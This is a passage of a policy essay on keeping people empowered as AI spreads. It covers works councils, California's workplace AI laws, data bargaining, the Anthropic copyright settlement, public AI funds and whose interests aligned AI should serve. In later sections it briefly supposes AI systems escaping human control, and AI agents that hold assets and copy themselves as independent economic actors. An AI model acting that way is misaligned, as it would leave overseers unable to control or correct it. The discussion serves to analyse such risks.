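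European unions often bargain for a whole industry. In Belgium, talks in banking and insurance have linked training in AI to sector-wide funds, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The talks also draw on an older agreement that requires employers to inform and consult workers when new technology will significantly affect jobs. Spanish law goes further and requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

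### Works councils and robots

The best measurements of whether worker representation changes automation come from Germany. Employees there can elect a works council, which by law can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it and has a say over matters such as working hours and monitoring. In 2015, about 41% of German workers had a council at their workplace.

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) compared the effect of robots in plants with and without a works council. They studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and paired production workers there with similar workers in plants that had never used robots. They matched the workers on pay, experience, occupation, industry and several other characteristics, and made sure that either both workers in a pair had a works council or neither did. They followed these 17,721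 workers, in 718 plants, from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

Workers in plants that had a council and adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs there than their counterparts in plants without robots. Robots brought no such gain in plants without a council, and workers were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere after three years. Councils raised the employment of workers aged 55 and over by 2 percentage points. They also raised the wages of older workers and of those doing routine manual work by about 3.5%, mostly by preventing pay cuts.

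Plants with councils bought better robots, trained more of their workers during the change and had faster productivity growth afterwards. But in a later summary, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils limited the earnings gains of non-production workers. They also cite a 2021 study by Simon Jäger and others in which giving workers seats on company boards could increase capital investment.

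The councils helped people keep their jobs only where the plant could replace workers cheaply. Where labour was scarce, employers kept their staff with or without a council. A strike, by contrast, is weakest when replacements are easy to find. The difference is probably that a veto over dismissals is a legal right, which can protect workers even when they are easy to replace.

This is encouraging for legal rights in general, but the situation studied is very different from one in which AI does most work. Findeisen and colleagues measured the cost of finding other people, not the cost of machines. Employees choose whether to elect a council, so plants with one may differ in ways that the matching missed. The robots also took over only part of the work. A council can press an employer to retrain someone only if there is another task for that person to do.

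### California's ban on firing by software

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, if they rely "primarily" on one, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer must also tell the worker that it used the system. The act does not define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably argue about its meaning in court.

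The act covers how an employer decides to fire someone, but it doesn't stop the employer from giving the job to a machine. A second new law, SB 951, covers that case but requires only disclosure. When automation causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice must list the functions it is automating and carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement", according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. This could at least discourage AI-washing, because an employer that publicly blames AI for layoffs would have to explain why its notice doesn't mention it.

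The act's history shows how much a legal right depends on politics. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling it "overly broad". That version also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The one he signed does not, and ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) notes that this leaves out gig workers, whom the earlier version would have protected. The state's union federation sponsored the new bill, which passed 28 to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate.

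Unions had campaigned hard between the veto and the signature. In February 2026 Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions with more than 15 million workers, went to Sacramento to support the state federation's leader, Lorena Gonzalez. The Los Angeles Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* reported Gonzalez's warning that members would not have "a lot of motivation to walk a lot of precincts" for candidates who ignored the threat to their jobs. She was threatening to withhold members' volunteer work, knocking on doors for Democrats at elections, rather than their paid work.

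Money can replace some of those volunteers. The same article reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, had raised $125 million from sources including backers of Palantir and OpenAI. It is hard to say how much the unions' threat achieved. Newsom got a narrower version of the bill, but he had already said in his veto letter that he wanted one and that he shared the concerns behind the bill.

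### The people who build AI

Staff at frontier developers have leverage that most workers are losing. Few people can do their jobs, so for now c is very high. A November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that staff who worry about safety should consider organising instead of resigning. It claims that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave, even if the law didn't require it to.

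Employees could bargain without a formal union, because American labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. A company may not fire people for joining such a group or for planning demands together. The post suggests several demands, including more openness about how the company divides its computing power and a deadline for admitting the independent evaluators that companies promised in September, at the height of the campaign to "pace the frontier". Executives might even welcome an organised staff, since outsiders would have more reason to believe the company's promises if employees were ready to protest when it broke them.

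The boldest proposal is for staff at rival companies to make agreements with each other. Suppose OpenAI's executives want to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will build it if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If both groups refuse to build it, neither company needs to fear that the other will. That would reduce the pressure to race without reducing the number of competitors although, as acknowledged in the post, Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead.

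The law protects strikes over working conditions, but not strikes for the good of humanity. Some safety demands concern both, such as protecting whistleblowers and staffing safety teams. A strike over the automation of AI research would probably be protected too, because automation threatens the researchers' own jobs. A strike over the risk that AI might destroy the world probably would not be, since the danger would have to damage the workplace more than it damages everything else. The law also lets companies hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards.

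Antitrust law is another obstacle. Agreements between groups of workers attract less scrutiny than agreements between companies, but the post says its own example may be close to illegal, especially if it looked like a disguised deal between the two chief executives. An officially recognised union would have stronger antitrust exemptions and could require the company to bargain, but would have less freedom to campaign on issues other than working conditions. American labour law also excludes supervisors, so it may not protect senior researchers who manage a team.

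The post's reply to most of these points is that researchers are so hard to replace that they barely need legal protection. That is plausible today, but their power will last only as long as it stays true, and the post itself warns that AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027. If so, they would do better to demand things that will last after they become replaceable, such as evaluators with a binding right of access.

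Researchers can address the AI-power diagnosis directly by refusing to build a system that nobody can monitor. They are a less reliable check on owners, because many of them hold shares in their employers, and a researcher who would strike over a dangerous design may not object to selling software that monitors warehouse staff.

### Pooling data

The wage formula also works for data if y is the value the data add to a model, c is the cost of getting equally useful data elsewhere, and w0 is the least the seller would accept. That minimum is often close to zero, because the seller keeps the original after selling a copy. For any one person, c is also close to zero, since a model trained on hundreds of thousands of books would be little worse without any particular one.

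People can change this by acting together. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 authors have one book each. The developer could replace any single book for 10, but replacing the whole collection would cost 1,000 per book. With a minimum price of zero and a bargaining strength of 0.5, each author gets 5 by negotiating alone and 500 if they all negotiate together.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make the fullest case for this approach. They note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so a competitive market pushes its price towards zero. Its producers have earned a living partly because copyright protects them and partly because extracting what was useful from a mass of documents used to take a lot of work. AI does that work cheaply and can also use the parts of a text that copyright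 doesn't protect, so more of the value goes to whoever has the capital to process information on a large scale.

Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users appoint organisations to bargain on their behalf. These organisations would negotiate payment, limits on what developers may do with the data, and requirements to report how they use it. The limits matter for relative disempowerment because they would give people a say in how companies use AI, in addition to any payment. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would do as much, given the political influence of AI companies. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power widely, since the best closed models may stay ahead and profiting from either kind takes capital.

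Vincent and colleagues draw on earlier research into "data leverage", the power people have over technology companies that need their data. In a data strike, users stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. They can also take their data to a competitor. But each striker gives up a useful service and makes almost no difference alone, so most people have a reason to leave striking to others. A strike also comes too late for data that a model has already learned from.

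Collective licensing is more practical for people who create things for a living. One organisation sells licences for many creators and shares out the fees, as music societies do when radio stations play songs. But antitrust law can hinder joint bargaining even when the creators have little power. Most authors are self-employed, so they count as competing businesses, and competitors who agree on a price may be breaking the law. Vincent and colleagues therefore want competition authorities to create a "safe harbour", a rule that clarifies which joint bargaining is legal.

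### What Anthropic paid for

The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic. Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that building a library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

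The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual legal minimum of $750 for copyright damages. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works. Participation in such cases is normally below 10%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Lawyers receive $100 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). After that fee and about $15 million in administrative costs, the remaining money would come to roughly $3,100 per claimed work if divided equally, and authors often have to share this with their publishers.

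A class action solves some of the problems of a data strike. It includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, and the owners of only 1,802 works validly did. It also lets thousands of competing authors accept one price without an antitrust problem. But the definition covered only books with a registered copyright, so people whose forum posts or product reviews help train models received nothing.

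Anthropic paid for pirating the books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book owes its author nothing more for the training. The author's leverage is then worth about the price of the book. The Authors Guild adds that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but deleting them does not remove what a model has learned from them.

The authors gave up only their claims about Anthropic's past copying. They can still sue over what its models produce or over anything it did on or after 25 August 2025. The value of those claims depends on what higher courts decide about training.

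### What the courts have left open

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeal court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that ROSS had paid for about 25,000 training memos that used Westlaw's summaries of points of law. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters because ROSS used the summaries for much the same purpose as Westlaw and competed with it.

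Two parts of the reasoning could help other owners of data. First, the court counted harm to a possible market for AI training licences as well as harm to Westlaw's own sales. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) predicts that lawyers will cite this in other AI cases. This part of the ruling gives creators a reason to set up collective licensing now, because a working market would be evidence that unlicensed copying costs them sales. Second, the court gave weight to ROSS not needing the summaries, since it could have trained on the court opinions themselves, which are free. This weakened ROSS's justification for copying, even though a free substitute would weaken the seller in a negotiation.

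The ruling does not settle the question for models like ChatGPT, because ROSS's search engine only found existing passages and the court said that systems which create new text are different. Lower courts have mostly favoured developers of those systems, with reservations. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that large numbers of AI-generated works could hurt the market for human ones enough to change the result in another case. The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by The New York Times, are still pending. In October the unions of Hollywood's writers, actors, directors and musicians filed a brief supporting the newspaper.

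### Could everyone receive a data dividend?

Copyright helps people who make things that others would pay for. Some people want companies to pay everyone for their data, through a "data dividend". The payments would be small. If Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement had gone to all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States instead of the owners of particular books, each would have received a single payment of about $4.40.

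If AI companies had $200 billion a year in American revenue and had to pay out 5% of it, each person in the United States would get about $29 a year, which would not prevent even absolute disempowerment. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly 400 times the $10 billion that the companies would pay out. Only a tax on a large part of the economy could fund such payments, and they would not be the market price of anyone's data.

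### Training one's own replacement

Workers supply data as well as labour when their employer records how they do their jobs and uses the recordings to train an AI system. A claims handler who explains each decision in writing as part of her job may also be lowering the cost of an AI system that could replace her. In the earlier example, she earns 70 while no AI can do the work. If recordings of her work help to produce a system that costs 45, her wage falls to 42.5. She should therefore want a good deal of money before she agrees to be recorded.

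But if the employer can learn the same thing from her colleagues, refusing will not save her wage, and she may as well accept a small bonus. If all of them reason this way, they all end up worse off. A union can refuse for everyone or demand a share of the savings. The WGA already tells its members to refuse when a studio asks to use AI transcription in a pitch meeting, because the transcript amounts to written work the studio has not paid for. Actors' contracts require consent and payment before a studio makes a digital replica of a performer.

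Most employees have no such protection, and their employers usually own what they produce at work. California's new laws do little to change this. They ban tools that infer employees' emotions and let workers ask for a description of the data behind an automated dismissal, but they do not let workers refuse to have their ordinary work used to train their employer's systems.

### When developers need less human data

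Developers have been looking for alternatives to human data. One is synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model generates for training. Another is learning by trial, in which a model attempts a problem many times and keeps the methods that lead to a correct answer. Both lower c, the cost of replacing human data. If synthetic data could replace the 1,000 authors' collection for 100 per book instead of 1,000, each author would get 50 instead of 500 with the same bargaining strength.

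Learning by trial works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and programming. It is less useful for judging whether a joke is funny or whether a nurse has comforted a patient. It also can't supply new facts, such as what happened at yesterday's council meeting. Journalists and scientists who provide such facts should therefore keep some leverage, while novelists whose published books are already in the training data have less. People who use AI assistants every day also supply new data, though few think of it as something they could withhold.

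Withholding data gives people the least leverage if AI systems are escaping everyone's control. It works mainly before training, when the developer still needs people's data. A system that gathers its own data by acting in the world would need little from them. Workers can at least refuse to build or maintain a system.

### Who can afford to pay?

Licensing could also strengthen the largest AI companies, which is the opposite of what Vincent and colleagues want. Suppose every developer had to license 500,000 books at $3,000 each, a total of $1.5 billion. That is 3% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion annually, but thirty years' revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million. Google and Microsoft also collect a lot of data through their own products, so they would have less to buy than a newcomer.

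Vincent and colleagues suggest that smaller developers look for high-quality data in a particular field and build relationships with the people who supply it. That may work for a company that makes a tool for radiologists, but a general assistant needs some data from every field. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to newcomers. At 3%, the start-up would pay $1.5 million and the large company would still pay $1.5 billion. Publishers may dislike selling the same books to a start-up for a thousandth of the price when it might grow as large as Anthropic.

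## Would public AI or shared ownership give people lasting control?

Licence fees only go to people who have something a developer wants. A government could give everyone a claim on AI, including people with nothing to withhold. It could pay for computing power and models that anybody may use, hold shares in AI companies for the public, or tax the companies' profits and distribute the money. These proposals differ in who makes the decisions and in what happens if a small group takes over the government, though politicians often treat them as the same.

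| Proposal | Who decides | Who receives income | If a small group captures the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI | The agency or university that runs the computers | Nobody directly, though users get cheap or free access | It can cut off funding or critics, but cannot recall models that people have already downloaded |
| Shared ownership | The managers of a public fund, or citizens who hold shares themselves | Citizens, through payments or public services | It controls the fund's votes in every company at once |
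| Taxes on AI profits | The companies run themselves and the legislature sets the tax | The treasury, then whoever the legislature chooses to pay | It can keep the money or pay only its supporters |

### Public computing power and models

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers free access to computing power, data and models. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. That is about $430 million a year, or 0.4% of the $109 billion that Stanford University estimates private investors put into American AI in 2024. The estimate leaves out what companies such as Google spend on their own data centres. The pilot relied on gifts from the industry, including $30 million worth of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud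 credits from Microsoft, so academics who use it to study AI companies may be using computers that those companies lend them.

California has planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI provides for a consortium to design it and report by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it.

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They published the training data and methods along with the model, and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training. The wider Swiss programme behind Apertus received about 20 million francs from the body that funds the federal universities, roughly what private investors put into American AI every two hours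 in 2024.

The European Union is aiming for a larger scale. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", which it wants to build with private partners. Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) puts the new investment that American cloud companies have lined up at more than £1 trillion. That is more than fifty times the size of the EU fund, and both figures cover several years.

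Public models can be useful without matching the best private ones. They give buyers a fallback, which can get them better terms, just as a better fallback gets a worker a better wage in the last section's formula. A hospital that can run Apertus on its own computers can switch to it if a supplier raises its prices or demands patients' data, so long as Apertus does the job well enough. The hospital keeps that option even if a later Swiss government dislikes the model, because nobody can take back the downloaded copy. But it still needs computers to run the model on, and someone else may control those.

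Free access to public AI weakens suppliers' power over their customers, but it does much less for people who have lost their wages. It provides no income, and if everyone can use the same model, nobody can earn much by selling work the model can do.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) are more hopeful about access, provided that the government spreads it widely. They want people and small firms to adapt models to their own knowledge and taste, so that these people and firms stay useful for longer and have time to acquire a share of the AI economy. They oppose moving frontier AI into a single government-run project, which they consider the most likely way to make citizens irrelevant. NAIRR and Apertus are closer to what they want, though both are small.

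### Half the shares in every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the most ambitious proposal for public ownership in June 2026. His bill would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over 50% of their stock to a fund, which he estimates would be worth $7 trillion. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, the fund would pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The president would nominate and the Senate would confirm a seven-member commission to run the fund, and the commission could use the fund's votes to block decisions that would harm the country.

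A yearly payment of $1,000 would not support anyone who had lost their job, but if AI made the companies ten times as valuable, the same 5% would come to about $10,000 a person. The best argument for owning shares is that the payments grow with the value of AI, possibly just as wages are falling. Households with savings can buy that protection themselves, but most people who depend on their wages own few shares.

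The payments could reduce the public's control, however. Fortune (2026) describes the 5% as a dividend that the AI companies are expected to pay, but growing companies usually reinvest their cash, and many pay no dividend. If the companies paid nothing, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments. Selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce its stake in each company from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

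The bill would also give half the votes in all the leading AI companies to a commission of only seven people. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, the commission's influence would extend beyond AI to the wider American economy. The bill calls the commission independent and bipartisan, but a president with a loyal Senate might fill it with allies. That president could then influence every leading AI company through one commission, rather than having to put pressure on several rival boards as now.

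OpenAI proposed a gentler version two months before Sanders, in an April policy paper describing a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Cor Summit reports that AI companies would provide some of the starting money, and that the fund would invest in a diversified mix of AI companies and other businesses. Diversifying the fund lowers its risk but gives it a smaller share of each company, and so fewer votes. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about handing over half the stock.

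The companies may have other reasons for wanting the government as a part-owner. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats OpenAI's paper as advertising from a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government whose payments to citizens depend on AI companies' share prices will hesitate to pass a law that lowers them.

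### Income without control

In August 2025 the American government took a stake of roughly 10% in Intel, the chip maker, but it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Taxpayers gain if Intel does well, but they have very little say in how it is run.

Claassen (2021) argues in *Property and Political Power* that only "discretionary property", which its holders can invest as they choose, gives them political power. A citizen who receives a yearly cheque from a fund cannot sell her share of the fund, move it to another company or vote with it. She has an income, but the fund's managers hold whatever power comes with the property.

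Governments could give the shares to people directly, but poorer people would have the most reason to sell. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies. A law could forbid citizens to sell their shares but let them vote the shares or choose a representative to do it. That would give them more control than a cheque does, although most small shareholders today don't vote.

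Alaska shows how a fund without individual control works. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 the Alaska Permanent Fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* puts the payments at $1,000 to $2,000, which is about right for most recent years. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of that year's dividend. The state supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's savings but not the payments to residents. Politicians now argue about the size of the dividend nearly every year.

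However, no governor has abolished it, perhaps partly because everyone gets the same cheque, so a cut angers every household at once. Texas and New Mexico mainly use their funds for education, according to Fortune. Schools do more for children than a cheque their parents might spend on something else, but few parents would notice if a captured government slowly reduced the fund's contribution.

### Taxing AI profits

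Taxes are simpler because the government does not need to own or manage anything. OpenAI's paper suggests collecting less from wages and more from corporate income, capital gains and automated labour, since wage taxes will raise little if few people earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue to pay people and subsidise human work in important fields.

A profits tax on AI developers raises money only if they make profits. Competition could keep their margins low even if AI transforms the economy. Most of the gains would then go to the businesses that use AI, and the government would have to tax them too. Shares, by contrast, are worth something even before a company is profitable. But a legislature can adjust a tax as it learns who is making the money, and a tax does not require the government to sit on the boards of companies it regulates.

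Countries also compete for AI companies. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes these companies heavily to fund a basic income may fall behind countries that do not. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about any measure that gives up economic value to limit the influence of AI. The more value it gives up, the more companies gain by avoiding it, and if only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

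### Did land keep the aristocracy in power?

Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would keep people in charge for long, even if the public did get its half of the shares. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge points out that the landed aristocrats discussed in the first section seemed well placed to profit from industrialisation, because it needed huge investments and they owned most of the capital. Yet within one or two centuries they were a minor force.

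Millidge thinks landowners fell behind because factories and railways replaced farmland as the most valuable kind of capital, and most of the growth came from new companies. Investors can't buy a share of every company, since many of the best start small and grow without much outside money. Landlords could charge farmers nearly all they could afford because they knew what each field produced. They couldn't do that to factory owners whose businesses they didn't understand, so the factory owners kept more of their gains and reinvested them.

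Even a small leak adds up. Suppose newcomers capture a fraction *l* of the economy in each round of growth, and existing owners keep the rest. After *n* rounds, the original owners' share is

(1 − *l*)ⁿ.

If *l* is 1%, their share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have usually kept less than half, and if *l* is 50%, the original owners have 3% after five rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. In a future economy, the newcomers could be AI systems that trade on their own account. People might then become much richer while their share of the economy shrank towards zero, which would be relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment.

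The formula assumes that owners have to win their whole share again in every round, which exaggerates the loss for assets such as land and ports. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that predicts the opposite problem, in which AI freezes everyone's share of wealth. According to this argument, nobody can get rich by founding a company once AI does all the work, and if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone's savings will grow at the same rate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also expects some people, though only a small fraction of humanity, to keep earning a large income from capital after wages end.

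How well a public fund would work depends on which forecast is right. If shares freeze, a fund set up beforehand would protect people indefinitely, while one set up afterwards would have to take wealth from its owners. If shares erode, a fund that holds only today's companies will shrink however early it starts. Sanders's bill addresses this part of Millidge's argument. According to Newsday, any new company that reached the sales threshold would also have to hand over stock, so the public would gain a stake in newcomers without having to guess which ones would succeed. Such a levy could work even on a company run entirely by AI, provided a government can still enforce it.

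The history is also less bleak than Millidge's summary suggests. In *Landed England*, Nairn discusses the historian F. M. L. Thompson, who set out to explain why the social order built on landed estates survived so long after land lost its economic superiority. Part of the reason is surely that the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, well over a century after the first cotton mills. The aristocrats' institutions delayed their decline for generations, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to delay humanity's, though AI may transform an economy faster than steam did.

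Millidge's last reason is harder to answer. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and usually intervene only to stop the worst abuses. If AI systems run the company faster than people can follow, its human owners could lose practical control long before they lose their shares.

### The comparison with oil states

Another objection is that a government that lives on income from AI may have less reason to serve its people. In political science, a "rentier state" is one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. It has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Drago and Laine argue that AI will give governments and companies the same incentives, which they call the "intelligence curse". They expect it to be worse than the curse of oil, because an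 oil state still needs some workers and soldiers, and its rulers know that the wells will run dry.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies began to supply as large a share in other countries as oil does in these two, that would be a sign the curse had begun.

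Oil income benefits citizens far more in some autocracies than in others. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil wealth, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt, which leads them to pay for public services when the threat is serious. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat.

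Norway did better than either. It taxes oil profits at 78%, owns two-thirds of its largest oil company and invests its oil revenue abroad through a fund that Tom's Hardware values at $2.3 trillion, or about $400,000 for each Norwegian. Because the fund invests abroad, it doesn't depend on the industry that pays into it. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so a crash in AI shares would reduce both its capital and its payments.

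Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse but doubt that many countries can copy it. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided this decline. This supports building institutions early. Many of the countries where AI companies operate are, like Norway, long-established democracies.

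But Norway is a limited test. If oil provides 30% of its government's revenue, the other 70% comes mostly from workers and the businesses that employ them, so a government that neglected its citizens would soon be short of money. Alaska is a closer test. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and for decades lived largely on oil, and its voters still choose their governors. But Alaskans are also citizens of a much larger country, whose federal government runs its own courts and taxes their wages. Neither case shows what happens to a democracy when no level of government needs its people's work.

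Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution leaves people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. This applies to both taxes and public funds, but some designs are less exposed to it. Alaska's constitution protects its fund's savings but not the payments to residents, and a constitution could protect both. Several independent funds would be harder to capture than a single commission, and citizens could elect the managers. A captured government could still ignore the constitution, but it would have to do so openly and anger everyone who receives a payment. These rules are easier to pass while politicians still need workers and taxpayers.

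### One more racer, or a safer place to build?

All of this assumes that people can still control AI systems and companies. If the systems are escaping control, a public share in their profits won't restore it. The effect of public AI in that case depends on what the government builds.

Apertus adds very little to the race because it is far less capable than the leading models. Gigafactories could add more, since a European company that rents 100,000 chips might use them to train a rival to GPT or Claude. In the models of AI races from the antitrust section, another developer at the frontier usually increases the danger.

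A government laboratory would have no shareholders or customers to lose, so it could spend an extra year on testing, let outside scientists inspect its work, and refuse to release a model it could not monitor. But Kulveit and colleagues expect states to hand more of their work to AI for fear of falling behind other states in defence and economic planning. A laboratory that answers to the military might have even less freedom to wait than a company does.

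A government AI laboratory might also escape inspection. From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, and it later regulated the industry as well. Critics complained that its safety regulation was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress passed a law splitting it into separate agencies. A government that builds frontier AI would need a similar separation from the start, with inspectors who do not report to the head of the laboratory.

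Shared ownership could also slow the race between developers, because a fund that owns half of every large developer has little reason to care which one wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers take more care when they mind less about losing to each other. The fund's commissioners could vote against a dangerous training run at one company without fearing that a rival would go ahead, since the fund would part-own the rival too. But as The New Republic points out, the bill would tie taxpayers to the success of the AI companies. A commissioner who voted for a long pause could be reducing the payment everyone receives from the fund. Companies in China would also be outside the fund's control.

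Millidge proposes preventing AI systems from becoming independent economic actors that can support and copy themselves. He would allow AI tools and agents that work under human instruction, and he recommends rules requiring a human in the loop, or at least systems that people can audit and control. A public shareholder could press for the same limits by voting against plans to let AI systems hold assets or run subsidiaries on their own. To do this well, it would need its own engineers with access to the systems, because commissioners who relied on the managers' reports would know no more than any other shareholder.

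## Does aligning AI systems protect people from the systems' owners?

A public shareholder could vote for AI systems that people can control, but engineers would still have to build them, which is the work of alignment. Whether alignment protects people from the systems' owners depends on whose intentions the systems follow. A system perfectly aligned with its owner would do whatever the owner asked, including things a human employee would refuse.

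### How developers shape a model's conduct

A developer first decides which texts to leave out, then trains a model to predict huge amounts of the remaining text. At this stage the model can continue a fraudulent letter about as well as an honest one, so the developer has to choose how it should behave and train it further.

Some developers write these choices down. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Both broadly rank the parties that can instruct the model, with the developer first, then the business that builds a product on the model, and then the person using the product. An airline can therefore tell its booking assistant to discuss only flights, and a passenger who wants help with homework cannot override that instruction.

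The developer then has the model attempt many tasks, human raters or other AI models score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Raters follow the developer's guidelines, so a developer that tells them to reward whatever pleases the user will get a different model from one that also tells them to consider people outside the conversation.

Before release, staff test the model by putting it in awkward situations, such as giving it a task it can't complete honestly. OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass an alignment test before its own staff may use them. Someone has to decide what counts as failing. A model that helps a user hide a car's defects from a buyer would pass a test of obedience to users but fail a test of honesty towards everyone else.

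### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues the goals of the person or company that operates it, whatever the effect on others. A socially aligned system pursues society's broader goals and takes into account everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, a developer wants his system for screening job applicants to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The system infers it from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another example, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it is increasing political polarisation but leaves it running. The system does what its operator wants but harms society.

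Direct alignment is already difficult because the operator has to work out what she wants and convey it to the system, which then has to turn it into the right actions. Social alignment also requires a way to weigh one person's interests against another's. Suppose a pricing system can raise its operator's profit by 10 at a cost of 4 to each of three customers. A directly aligned system would do so, but a socially aligned system that counts everyone equally would not, because the total effect is 10 − (3 × 4) = −2. If the operator's gain counted one and a half times as much, the total would be 15 − 12 = 3, and the socially aligned system would also raise the profit.

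Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can build a system that weighs everyone's welfare ideally. They would settle for the comparisons of people's welfare that a society can reach a view on, and they expect that laws, social norms, markets and technical design will all be needed to make operators respect those comparisons.

The word "operator" can also cover several parties with different interests. Suppose a warehouse company licenses an assistant for its staff, and a packer asks it whether she can refuse overtime. An assistant aligned with her would help her refuse, while one aligned with her employer might tell her how much the team needs her. One aligned with the law would explain the overtime rules, but it could do little for her if they gave her no right to refuse. One aligned with the public would consider her health, her colleagues' workload and the customers' parcels, and somebody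 would have to decide how much each matters.

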